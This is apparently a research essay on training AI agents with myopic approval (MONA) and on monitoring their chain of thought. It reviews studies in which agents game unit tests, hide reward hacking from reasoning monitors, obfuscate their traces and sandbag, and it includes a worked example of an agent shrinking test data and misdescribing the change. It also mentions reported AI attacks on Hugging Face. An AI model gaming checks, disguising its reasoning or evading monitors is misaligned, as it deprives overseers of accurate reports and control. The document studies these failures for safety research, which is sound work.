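"Optimal" here means optimal for the measured reward. For the employee who sets her own targets, ideal approval in the sense of Theorem C.3 would add the December bonus to the January score and so favour easy targets. The theorem shows that MONA can be as capable as ordinary reinforcement learning, but the approval that achieves this also reintroduces the hack.

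Theorem C.4 has a less demanding condition, which is that the approval measures how well some expert $\pi$, perhaps the approver, would do from the new situation. The theorem guarantees that the agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose the expert chooses between two thoughts with equal probability, and would succeed 50% of the time after the first and 80% after the second, or 65% overall. The agent always chooses the second thought and, if it continues as well as the expert would, succeeds 80% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues present this as an advantage over imitation, which would only match the expert.

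The approver still needs to know those two percentages. Measuring them by having the expert finish the problem many times would give the Math-Shepherd score, with the expert writing the continuations. MONA instead requires the approver to predict the percentages, and neither theorem covers prediction errors.

A standard calculation shows how the approver's errors could add up. If the approver misjudges the value of each thought by at most $\varepsilon$, it may overrate a poor thought by $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by $\varepsilon$, so the agent can lose up to $2\varepsilon$ at each choice and $2\varepsilon T$ over $T$ thoughts. To guarantee that these errors lower the chance of success by no more than 0.2 over 1,000 thoughts, the approver would have to judge each thought to within 0.0001.

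Approving every thought separately is the worst case. A poor thought often does little harm, because the model can notice the problem and go back. But predicting values well is difficult even in a simple setting. In Heath's small grid world, for example, the agent rarely behaved as intended when the approver was learned.

### Where a thought ends and what a dead end is worth

The early studies avoided the question of where a thought ends by using line breaks, and Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line. A reasoning trace has no such natural divisions, but under MONA's definition any reward ends a step, so the trainer can create them. Very short thoughts are hard to score, because it is unclear how useful a single word such as "However" is. In a long thought, the approver can miss one dubious sentence among nine good ones. If the model's own line breaks set the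 boundaries, the model has some control over what the approver scores together.

Myopic training does remove one incentive to write extra lines. When every approved line earns a positive score and earlier lines also get credit for later scores, a model can raise its total by writing more lines. When each line is approved as a separate step, extra lines add nothing to the reward for earlier ones.

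Dead ends are harder to deal with. Uesato and colleagues told raters to look for the first major mistake, which could be false information or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. They labelled that step and everything after it as incorrect. If a model tries a substitution that fails and then goes back, this rule penalises both the attempt and the recovery. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first incorrect step, so they gave no credit for recoveries either. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) is more lenient. A logical step in a direction that turns out to be wrong can still be good, and so can a step that corrects an earlier mistake.

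Raters have to apply such a rubric without knowing what comes next. Suppose a quick check finds the cause of a bug 30% of the time. A rater who reads finished traces will see it fail in the other 70% of cases and may mark it as a waste of time in those. Those marks depend on later thoughts, which count as later actions when every thought is a step. A rater who sees only the trace so far, as Biddulph's does, has to give the check the same mark every time. Uesato's and Lightman's raters saw complete solutions, which matters little for judging whether a sum is correct but much more for judging whether an idea was worth trying.

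Raters reading the same text can still disagree about its reasoning. Even on grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their labelled data because the annotators either agreed too little with others or had flagged the problem as ambiguous.

### What a strict rater would reject

Approvers tend to favor tidy reasoning, and some rubrics require them to. *VersaPRM* tells raters to mark a step as bad if it would take extensive effort to verify, even when it is correct. Biddulph's preference for understandable thoughts has the same effect. This is partly deliberate, because MONA gives up strategies that the approver can't follow. It gives up more when useful reasoning often looks wrong to the approver.

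Puduppully and colleagues measured something close to this with small models trained on artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem defines quantities, such as the number of organs in a manatee, in terms of one another, and a program can check whether every line of a trace uses the right quantities. The models learned only from valid traces of problems with up to 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations, one model answered 2,376 of 4,096 correctly, but 750 of those answers (31.6%) had invalid traces.

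A rater who checked only the form and the arithmetic would reject 366 of the 750 and pass the other 384. Most of those contain a line that uses the wrong quantity but still reaches the right answer, sometimes because two quantities happen to be equal. A rater would have to compare each line with the original problem to notice the error.

Scoring each thought separately makes strictness less wasteful, since the rater can reject the faulty line and approve the rest. If a trace has 20 lines and faults are independent, a 31.6% chance of at least one fault means fewer than 2% of lines are faulty.

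In other cases a strict rater would reject reasoning that works. The researchers trained another model on traces whose opening sentences they had scrambled into unreadable blocks. With the mildest scrambling, none of its traces passed the check, yet it answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces and 17.7% for one trained to answer without a trace. An approver who scored lines by their true usefulness, as Theorem C.3 requires, might have to approve some of the gibberish. Biddulph's rater would reject it, which would keep the trace readable but might make the model less capable.

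A tidy chain of thought is also weak evidence of good reasoning. The model trained on clean traces almost never calculated a quantity it didn't need. But when the researchers asked a different question about the same problem, it sometimes calculated quantities that only the original question required. Its tidiness came at least partly from imitating its training traces and from how the questions were posed. These models are tiny and weren't trained with reinforcement learning, so we can infer little about current agents from the percentages.

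### Rating a trace of 50,000 tokens

If an average thought takes 50 tokens, a trace of 50,000 tokens contains 1,000 thoughts. By comparison, Uesato's raters marked solutions of about six lines each. The table shows the estimated work of scoring all 1,000 thoughts in one trace. The length of the debates comes from a commenter under the MONA blog post, who imagined three models spending 10,000 tokens on each action. The other figures are assumptions.

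| Method | Work for one trace |
|---|---|
| A human spends 30 seconds on each thought | 8.3 hours |
| Models debate each thought for 10,000 tokens | 10 million tokens written |
| A model finishes the trace 8 times from each thought | about 200 million tokens written |
| A trained approver reads the trace once | 50,000 tokens read |

Continuations take the most compute because each one has to complete the rest of the trace, which averages 25,000 tokens. Math-Shepherd's method therefore needs little compute only when solutions are short. A trained approver needs little compute because a process reward model can score every line in a single pass. This is why Biddulph uses humans and debates to train an approver rather than to score every thought directly.

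The approver still needs labels to learn from. Lightman's 800,000 labels would cover only 800 traces of this length, and a training run with a million traces would produce a billion thoughts. Humans could rate just one thought in 100,000, or 10,000 in total. At 30 seconds each, this would take 83 hours, but only if the raters already knew what came before. Reading the preceding 25,000 tokens takes about 80 minutes at 240 words a minute, which raises the total to roughly 13,000 hours. Debaters could save much of this time by pointing the rater to the few earlier sentences that matter, if they choose those sentences honestly.

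## What happens to reasoning when reward reaches it

An approver able to score every reasoning trace might still have a reason not to, because training on the score changes what the model writes, and a reasoning monitor relies entirely on that writing. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI researchers, who measured how much reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor and then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward.

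### Catching cheats by reading their reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues observed OpenAI's most advanced model of the time as it trained on programming tasks. The model had to extend a codebase so that all its unit tests, which are small automatic checks, would pass. It found two tricks that worked in nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. The researchers could find both afterwards with a simple text search, so they had a true count to measure their monitors against.

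The monitor was GPT-4o, which was much weaker at programming than the agent. One version read only the agent's tool calls and outputs, while the other also read its reasoning.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Average of the two | Flags that matched either trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | about 81% |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | about 77% |

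The last column understates the flags' accuracy, because both monitors checked for any kind of cheating and the text search found only these two kinds.

An approver who never sees the trace has the same evidence as the weaker monitor, which missed many instances of two rather crude tricks. Hiding the trace from the approver removes the incentive to write persuasive reasoning, but it can also lead the approver to approve bad actions.

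### Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward

In their second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced agent on similar tasks. They told it not to edit the tests but left it able to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the agent's edits to the tests. This time GPT-4o read only the reasoning.

An agent rewarded only for passing the tests cheated more and more, and wrote about it in its traces. By halfway through training, the monitor caught nearly all of its cheating. The researchers then trained another agent, rewarding it only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged nothing. This agent wrote more honest solutions and cheated less overall, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

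The effect depended on how long training lasted. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also used the monitor as a filter, letting each agent make up to 32 attempts and keeping the first that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor produced more honest solutions than the filtered baseline and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, its cheating began to rise quickly, while the filtered baseline's stayed low. By the middle of training, the filter often rejected all 32 of the baseline's attempts, which is inconvenient but lets the developer see that something is wrong.

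The three-thought example predicts the same order of events under joint rating, with apparent progress first and disguise later. A developer could in principle stop training just before the disguise begins. Baker and colleagues point out that this requires knowing how often the model actually cheats, which they knew only because they built their tasks to measure it.

### Why the result does not settle the case of separate approval

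Let $R_a$ be 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and let $R_z$ be 1 if the monitor accepts the reasoning and 0 otherwise. The agent's reward was the product $R_z R_a$, which reinforced the reasoning and the actions together. This is joint rating with a product instead of a sum. Suppose honest code passes the tests 60% of the time and edited tests always pass.

| What the agent writes and does | $R_z$ | Average $R_a$ | Product |
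|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reasoning, honest code | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Open plan to cheat, edited tests | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless-looking reasoning, edited tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training on the product favours harmless-looking reasoning followed by cheating. If the trace were a separate approved step, its multiplier would be $R_z$ alone, so honest and harmless-looking reasoning would both have a multiplier of 1. Later cheating would not increase the trace's reward, so OpenAI's result is not by itself a reason to reject separate approved steps.

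If the trace and the action were scored separately, the action's multiplier would still be 1 for edited tests and 0.6 for honest code, whatever the trace contained. The trace's score would remove open plans to cheat, while the action's score would still teach the model to cheat. A reasoning monitor could then miss the cheating as badly as OpenAI's did, even without any reward for disguise.

An approver who looks at the action could prevent this. A command that edits a test file is easy to recognise, and a MONA approver who saw one could score it 0. In OpenAI's experiment, the tests alone judged the actions and the monitor saw only the reasoning. Baker and colleagues say that cheating this simple got through only because nobody was checking the actions. Their agent also worked in many steps and was trained on the result of the whole task, so the experiment included carry-back between actions,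 which MONA removes.

The loan experiment comes closest to testing separate approval. MONA's analyses stayed neutral there, but the monitor's score hardly varied and so exerted very little pressure. An experiment that combined strong pressure on the trace with separate approval of the action would be much more informative.

Baker and colleagues regard their monitor's reward as a form of process supervision. Researchers had traditionally credited process supervision with making models safer and easier to interpret, but here it made one harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some training on outcomes so that models can reason freely, and suggest that a trainer might supervise only part of the reasoning and leave the rest for monitoring.

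### When only the output earns the reward

Action-only rating leaves the trace unscored, but this does not guarantee a trace that monitors can use. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open-weight models with rewards that depended only on the output. Their update gives every token of the trace and the output the same multiplier, exactly as in action-only rating. In each of three tasks, the reward conflicted with the instructions:

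- The model had to answer within a word limit and earned its reward by exceeding it.
- The model had to compare two responses that people liked equally and earned more by favouring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
- The model had to solve a programming problem and earned its reward by passing some of the tests but not all.

The researchers also trained control models on rewards that matched the instructions. Both kinds of model received identical prompts, so a monitor could not succeed by spotting a suspicious hint that the trace had copied from the prompt. After training, the models with the wrong reward did the wrong thing 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor that read the instructions and the trace flagged only 18% of the bad responses. In the word-limit task, some answers ran to three times the limit after reasoning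 that was mainly about staying within it.

This training did not penalize honest reasoning. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that models mostly reason about what is in the prompt and still learn to produce whatever earns the reward. The three-thought example left out this case, in which the model keeps writing thought U but learns to follow it with the pleasing action. Once the same action follows every thought, all the thoughts earn the same score under action-only rating, so training does not push the model to write about its real aim.

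These rewards were cruder than an approver's would be, since hardly anyone would set a word limit and then approve an answer that broke it. The tricks also needed very little thought. OpenAI's baseline agent had no pressure on its reasoning either, yet it planned its cheating openly. One likely reason for the difference is that finding and changing the right test in a codebase takes some reasoning, so a trace that includes this reasoning gets more reward.

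In its risk update for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic makes the related argument that a model that leaves important information out of its trace must handle it within single passes through the network, which limits how sophisticated its reasoning about that information can be. If so, under action-only rating, an elaborate scheme should be visible in the trace more often than a simple bad habit. The purchasing agent's comparison of four combinations falls between the two in complexity, and a capable model might not need to write it down.

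Yan and Hewitt also propose a remedy called reward description training. They collect responses that earned different rewards during training and ask a language model to guess what the reward favours. They test each guess by putting it in the prompt of an untrained model, and keep the one that raises that model's reward. They then train with this description in the prompt, so that the model gets used to reasoning about the reward. In the comparison task, for example, a model trained this way wrote in its trace that it preferred the response labelled as Gemini's, whatever its content. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

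The method's main advantage is that the trainer doesn't need to know about the hack in advance. It leaves the bad reward in place and makes that reward's effects easier to see. A trainer using approval could apply the method to an approver's scores, and might learn what the approver rates too highly.

### How a penalty on the output reaches the trace

Trainers often penalise outputs that users shouldn't see, and these penalties can also change the model's reasoning. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* reports an experiment in which two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores. The system prompt told them to ignore the leak, but training rewarded the answer it favoured. In some runs, a model also lost reward if its summary for the user revealed that it had used the leak, but no penalty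 applied to its reasoning trace.

The models learned to exploit the leaks and stopped mentioning them in both the trace and the summary. This carried over to kinds of questions they had not trained on. In a medical test, a model recommended essential oils for a burn because the user believed in them, but its trace did not give that reason.

The evidence is fairly thin. The published graphs show the clearest of four runs, and when the researchers worked the leaks into ordinary prose, the effect carried over to only some of the tasks. The model could also cheat on every question without written reasoning, and earlier work by Emmons and colleagues found that obfuscation is less common when cheating requires such reasoning.

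The experiment followed *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), in which Drori and colleagues proposed two ways that pressure on the output could also affect the trace.

When the spillover works through the text, it depends on how the trace affects the output. The model writes its output after its trace, so a trace that mentions the leak makes the summary more likely to mention it too. Suppose that using the leak adds 1 to the reward and admitting it in the summary subtracts 1. If the summary admits it half the time after a trace that mentions the leak, and a tenth of the time after a trace that doesn't, the average rewards are 0.5 and 0.9. Under action-only rating, these are also the multipliers for the two traces, so training favours the trace that doesn't mention the leak by 0.4, although nobody has read either trace.

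Action-only rating loses some of its advantage when the action reveals the thought behind it. In the three-thought example, the openly manipulative thought F tied with the disguised thought D because the action revealed neither thought. But if a coding agent adds a comment explaining why it chose a command, an approver may recognize the manipulative thought and lower the score. F then earns less than D, and action-only rating begins to reward the disguise much as joint rating does. The approver's score is least likely to affect the trace when the action is short and contains no explanation.

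The spillover is parametric when it works through the weights. Suppose a trainer masks the trace and updates only the action's term, with a small learning rate $\eta$. The log-probability of any trace $z'$ then changes by about

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(z'\mid s)\;\approx\;\eta\,W_a\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z'\mid s)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s,z)$$

The product of the two gradients is positive if the changes that make the action more likely also make the trace more likely. A model that learns not to write about leaks in its summaries probably also becomes less likely to write about them elsewhere. The trace's multiplier $W_z$ does not appear in the formula, so leaving the reasoning unrewarded does not prevent this spillover.

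Drori and colleagues' two remedies address different parts of the problem. Reward targeting applies each part of the reward only to chosen tokens. In the example, the trainer would penalize only the summary and let the trace keep its credit for the answer, so the open and silent traces would both earn 1. Unrewarded reasoning is an extreme version in which none of the reward reaches the trace. The other remedy, mind and face training, uses one model to think and another to answer. Their gradients then apply to different weights, so the product in the formula is zero.

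| Set-up | Conditional spillover | Parametric spillover |
|---|---|---|
| One model, full reward on every token | yes | yes |
| One model, penalty on the output's tokens only | no | yes |
| Two models, full reward on both | yes | no |
| Two models, penalty on the answering model only | no | no |

Using both remedies closes both routes, but the thinking model still needs some reward to get better at thinking. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the trainer can give it the reward for completing the task. Finding a suitable reward is harder under MONA, because an approver's opinion of an action usually mixes how useful it seems with how acceptable it looks. The approver would have to score these separately, and the trainer would use only the usefulness score to reward the trace.

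Separate models can also still cooperate, as the loan agent did with the frozen model whose decisions served as its approval.

### Rewarding traces that predict the action

Obfuscation also appeared without any pressure on the trace in two of the three main environments that Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tested. Each environment allowed a simple hack:

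- In a set of Python exercises, the model could write code that passed only the two tests it had seen and not a hidden third one.
- In a set of hard mathematics problems, any negative number counted as a correct answer.
- In a translation task, the model had to express mathematical statements in the formal language Lean, and anything that compiled earned the reward, however meaningless.

The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and a similar model monitored its reasoning traces. When the model was rewarded only for the task, monitoring became much less accurate in the mathematics and Lean environments. The model wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the hack. Adding a reward for passing the monitor made monitoring worse in all three environments. On the Python exercises, the model cheated less for about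 400 training steps, then resumed cheating while evading the monitor. This is essentially the same result OpenAI found, in a much smaller model.

Anwar and colleagues analyse this with mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells you about another. Let $y$ be the property that a monitor looks for in the action, such as whether it is a hack. Let $\delta$ be the increase in accuracy that an ideal monitor gets from reading the trace as well as the prompt. In the notation used so far, they prove that

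$$\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(y;z\mid s)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(a;z\mid s)=I(y;z\mid s)+I(a;z\mid s,y)$$

The inequality limits how much reading the trace can improve any monitor's accuracy. If the trace carries 0.02 units of information about hacking, the improvement is at most 20 percentage points. The equation splits the trace's information about the action into information about hacking and information about everything else. A trace might show exactly which sorting method an agent will use but nothing about its plan to edit the tests. Monitoring therefore requires traces that are informative about actions, but that alone is not sufficient.

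The researchers nevertheless reward the total, $I(a;z\mid s)$, because a trainer can estimate it without knowing what a hack looks like. For each prompt they sample $K=16$ traces, each with its own action, and calculate

$$\hat I_i=\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s,z_k)$$

The estimate compares the action's probability after its own trace with its average probability after all sixteen traces. If an action has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.05 after each of the others, the estimate is about 2.1. If the model is equally likely to cheat after every trace, the estimate is 0. The reward therefore targets the failure that Yan and Hewitt observed, in which the action no longer depends on the reasoning.

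With this reward added, the monitor stayed accurate even though the model was also being trained to satisfy it. Cheating disappeared during training on the Python exercises and never emerged in mathematics. In Lean it fell but remained common enough to matter. On the first two tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as it did under a comparison method that rewards a trace whenever the monitor reaches the correct verdict. That method requires correct labels for every hack, which developers rarely have.

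A trace can look thorough and still be misleading. In a separate measurement, a language model rated from 0 to 4 how completely each trace explained the final answer. On the Python exercises, the average rating was 0.81 with the task reward alone, 1.67 with the monitor's reward added, and 2.60 with the information reward added as well. Adding the monitor's reward roughly doubled the rating but made the monitor less accurate.

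The information reward is a kind of joint rating, but it scores how well the trace and the action fit together instead of how good the trace looks. It is compatible with MONA if the trace and the action form one step, because it depends on nothing that happens after that step. It isn't compatible if they are approved as separate steps, because the trace's score would then depend on the later action.

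The method would also reward a private code that the model can read and the monitor can't, because it estimates information using the model's own probabilities. Anwar and colleagues did not generally see this happen, but they accept that it is possible. They also tried to provoke cheating on the information reward by telling a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, what the reward favoured. The share of traces containing at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The estimated information rose by about a quarter, an increase the researchers did not consider meaningful. Under the ordinary prompt, the model answered 81.6% of science questions correctly with the information reward and 91.4% without it, but the gap nearly disappeared under the prompts that described the reward.

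### What developers intend, and graders that saw reasoning by mistake

OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to keep their graders away from reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares the trace to private thought, because training teaches the model that it can think anything there without punishment. But the trace is not unrewarded in the sense used here. OpenAI adds that training searches for the reasoning most useful for reaching a high-reward answer, which is what happens under action-only rating. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to accept a somewhat weaker or more expensive model in exchange for readable reasoning, a tradeoff they call a "monitorability tax".

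Anthropic says in its risk update that it does not train models against monitors that read their reasoning, with two exceptions. Some example transcripts used in early training were written by previous models and passed through filters that had access to those models' reasoning. Those models had also learned from earlier ones that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, so each generation may inherit some of that habit.

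The other exception was an error that gave the code that calculated the reward access to the trace in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected their ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes the model's reasoning as generally readable and predictive of what the model does. It also reports a few training episodes in which researchers found internal signs that the model was thinking about its grader, although nothing about this appeared in the trace.

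The mistake happened more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* describes an earlier error with Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples but was concentrated near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not firmly decided to prevent it. According to a Webull news item, Anthropic later reported that the problem affected at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and new controls are supposed to bring that share below 0.1%.

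OpenAI found the same problem with an automated search of its past training runs. Before OpenAI published its account, Redwood Research examined it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The grader could see the reasoning in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training trajectories. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the model's results on the monitorability measure from *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed roughly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no change.

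Because of these mistakes, part of training used joint rating instead of the intended action-only rating. The effect depends on whether the graders used the reasoning they saw. A commenter on the account of Anthropic's errors argued that graders would have had no reason to use it, since a grader of office work only has to check whether the work is done. Another replied that a model acting as grader would naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic says that in some of the affected cases the graders included preference models, which score how good a response seems. This makes the second view more likely in those cases.

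Even a slight effect could add up. Under the simplified training rule used earlier, suppose that graders mark down a certain kind of thought by 0.01 in 1.5% of updates. The average disadvantage is then 0.00015 per update, which makes the thought a thousand times rarer after about 46,000 updates. If graders mark it down in 8% of updates, this takes about 8,600 updates. The rule is crude, and the calculation assumes that what the model learns in these updates carries over to tasks with ordinary graders. Still, the percentage alone is not reassuring, because outsiders don't know how much training these models received.

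Redwood's reviewer points out that if 0.1% of OpenAI's affected traces had mentioned a wish for power, and the grader had penalised only those, about 15 trajectories in a million would have been involved. The model might have learned to stop mentioning it, and the monitorability score would have stayed the same. The reviewer gave this kind of outcome a probability of perhaps 3% and said that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news had raised. OpenAI had also run experiments on how quickly such pressure changes reasoning, nearly all with more affected samples than any released model had. But these experiments tested other properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounds.

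Accidental grading may also matter less than ordinary spillover. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the account of Anthropic's errors, guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do, mainly for reasons other than accidental grading. Claude models don't distinguish sharply between thinking and answering, and they sometimes think in the answer, where training does apply pressure. Anthropic mentions the same possibility in its risk update.

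Developers can put pressure on reasoning even when no grader sees it. Baker and colleagues used their monitor to find faults in training tasks and then fixed them. This removes the hacks that the model plans openly but leaves the ones that the monitor misses, which training can go on reinforcing. They found no evidence of harm from this. Anthropic also acts on what its monitors find, but it tries to fix the underlying cause and does not use its monitors or audits to develop the fix. When Mythos Preview took reckless actions in early use, Anthropic added training tasks that rewarded it only for avoiding such behaviour, not for finishing the job. This removes the main incentive to hide reckless actions in those tasks, because hiding them earns no extra reward.

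Finding a grader that can see traces is much easier than measuring the damage. A random sample of 100 episodes has an over 99.9% chance of including an affected one if the error affects 8% of episodes, but only a 1% chance if it affects 0.01%. Greenblatt and his co-author therefore also suggest an automatic test that replaces the trace in a finished episode, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the reward changes. A trainer who believes an approver scores only the action could run the same test on the approver.

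## Leaving the reasoning unrated and monitoring it

If developers keep graders from seeing reasoning traces, nobody rates the reasoning during training, including any reasoning about how to fool the approver. In March 2025, during an online discussion of the OpenAI experiments by Baker and colleagues, Caleb Biddulph proposed accepting this and relying on a monitor. Under his proposal, the model reasons at every step about how to win approval, then presents an action, which the approver scores without seeing the reasoning. A monitor reads the trace, but its findings never affect the reward.

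### A private trace before every approved action

In this proposal, myopic optimization removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, as in any version of MONA, and the monitor has to catch single-step reward hacking.

Suppose a coding agent has to make a slow program faster. It notes in its trace that the approver reads the timing report but rarely opens the test data, so halving the data would look like a large improvement. It halves the data, describes the change as a tidy-up of the tests, attaches the report and earns a reward of 0.9. The monitor can flag this step because the trace contains the reason the agent left out of its explanation. If the approver also scored the trace, the agent would have an incentive to leave the reason out of that too.

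Biddulph describes the model as thinking about how to maximise approval. That description fits action-only rating better than unrewarded reasoning, because the model is unlikely to get better at such thinking unless the score reinforces it. But in the three-thought example, action-only rating made the openly manipulative thought F and the disguised thought D more common, and the helpful thought U less common. Training may therefore make the agent more inclined to manipulate its approver, so the monitor is essential.

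Biddulph compared the proposal to an earlier idea from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit. Kokotajlo would use two models, much as in mind and face training. One does the thinking, and the other, the "face", makes the result presentable. Biddulph's version repeats this division at every step, but a single model can do both, so spillover is possible through the shared weights.

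The monitor can do its job only under three conditions:

- The monitor's verdict must not become reward, even indirectly.
- The hack must need written reasoning, so that the model can't work it out in its head.
- The writing must stay readable, and the model must not be able to leave out the incriminating part.

There is some hope of meeting all three. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that if training does not directly supervise the trace, the trace may contain things that are penalised in the output, such as an intention to misbehave.

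### What to do with a flag

Once an agent is in use, the developer can respond to a flag without retraining it. AISI mentions automated safeguards and human review. In the purchasing example, software could hold the order until a manager had compared the suppliers.

The developer can also question the model. In December 2025, OpenAI tested follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while the original reasoning was still in the model's context. Monitors did better when they could read the reasoning the model wrote before answering the follow-up, especially when its original reasoning was short. They improved less when they saw only the answer, so the reasoning revealed more than the answer did. The method takes no extra work until someone wants a closer look. It would presumably stop working if a trainer rewarded reassuring answers.

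Traces also help to explain an incident afterwards. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

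Flags are harder to use during training because a developer can accidentally turn one into reward. In the earlier three-thought example, the thoughts are equally common, and the action's approval is 0.7 after U and 0.9 after F or D. The monitor flags F but never D. The table shows each thought's multiplier under action-only rating, after subtracting the average score.

| Use of the flag | U | F | D |
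|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Score flagged steps as zero | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.37 |
| Discard flagged steps | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Improve the approver | 0.13 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Scoring flagged steps as zero, the mistake OpenAI's experiment demonstrated, favours D the most. Discarding flagged steps also favours D, because F loses the reinforcement it would otherwise have received while D keeps its own.

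To improve the approver, the developer studies the flagged steps, learns which kind of action the approver overrates and gives the approver what it needs to recognise that action. In the table, this lowers approval of the pleasing action to 0.5 regardless of what the trace contains. D and F then both become rarer, even though the monitor never caught D. However, the developer still learns only about hacks that some trace has revealed.

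Blocking a flagged action during training is safer under MONA than under ordinary reinforcement learning. In ordinary training, a blocked agent may fail the task and lose the final reward. Training then carries that loss back to earlier steps and penalises the reasoning that got the agent caught. A MONA agent loses no reward for the current step if the task ends early, so the approver can score the proposed action as usual and software can then block it. This works only if no immediate reward depends on carrying out the action.

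Google DeepMind analysed a small training run in which the reward could depend on the model's thoughts, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Features of solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in the traces fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run that hid the thoughts from the reward, the models continued to mention hacks about as often as before.

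Some training on traces may be compatible with monitoring. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) apply the reward described earlier, for traces that predict the action, in a separate stage after ordinary training. They tried this on three kinds of model whose training had made their traces harder to monitor, by compressing the traces, penalising them for failing a monitor, or including invented documents. Monitorability improved in all three.

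### How much monitors catch

OpenAI's evaluations from December 2025 are the broadest test of whether traces reveal what a model is doing. The 13 evaluations cover 24 environments. In some, the researchers change one thing in the model's environment, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the trace why the behaviour changed. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the output, such as whether it contains a reward hack.

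In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets, along with code for the main measure, g-mean². In its basic form, g-mean² is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Monitors that could read the reasoning had an advantage over those that could not, and the advantage grew when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning did not clearly make the reasoning less informative in the two large training runs examined, though two runs are a small sample.

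The researchers also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of a hundred. A smaller model that thought for longer could often nearly match the capability of a larger model that thought briefly, and it was easier to monitor, though it used more computing power overall. A developer who follows Biddulph's proposal could use a smaller model in this way, since a longer trace makes no extra work for an approver who never reads it.

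Monitorability was very low on Scruples, a sycophancy task, which weakens the case for the proposal. Sycophancy is the typical single-step hack, so it is the behaviour that a monitor of approval-trained agents most needs to detect. A model may need little reasoning to flatter someone, so its trace may contain little evidence of it.

Where the model reasons also matters. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 underperformed on purpose without being caught 47% of the time when it reasoned in its visible answer, but only 8% when it reasoned in its thinking channel.

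### What a model can work out without writing

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers provide, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a version of this for the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are those that a circuit of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input gets. Checking whether a long string contains an odd number of ones is outside this class. With *T* written steps, the same kind of transformer can solve anything that a circuit of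 *T* gates can solve. Roughly, each token can record the output of one gate for later tokens to use.

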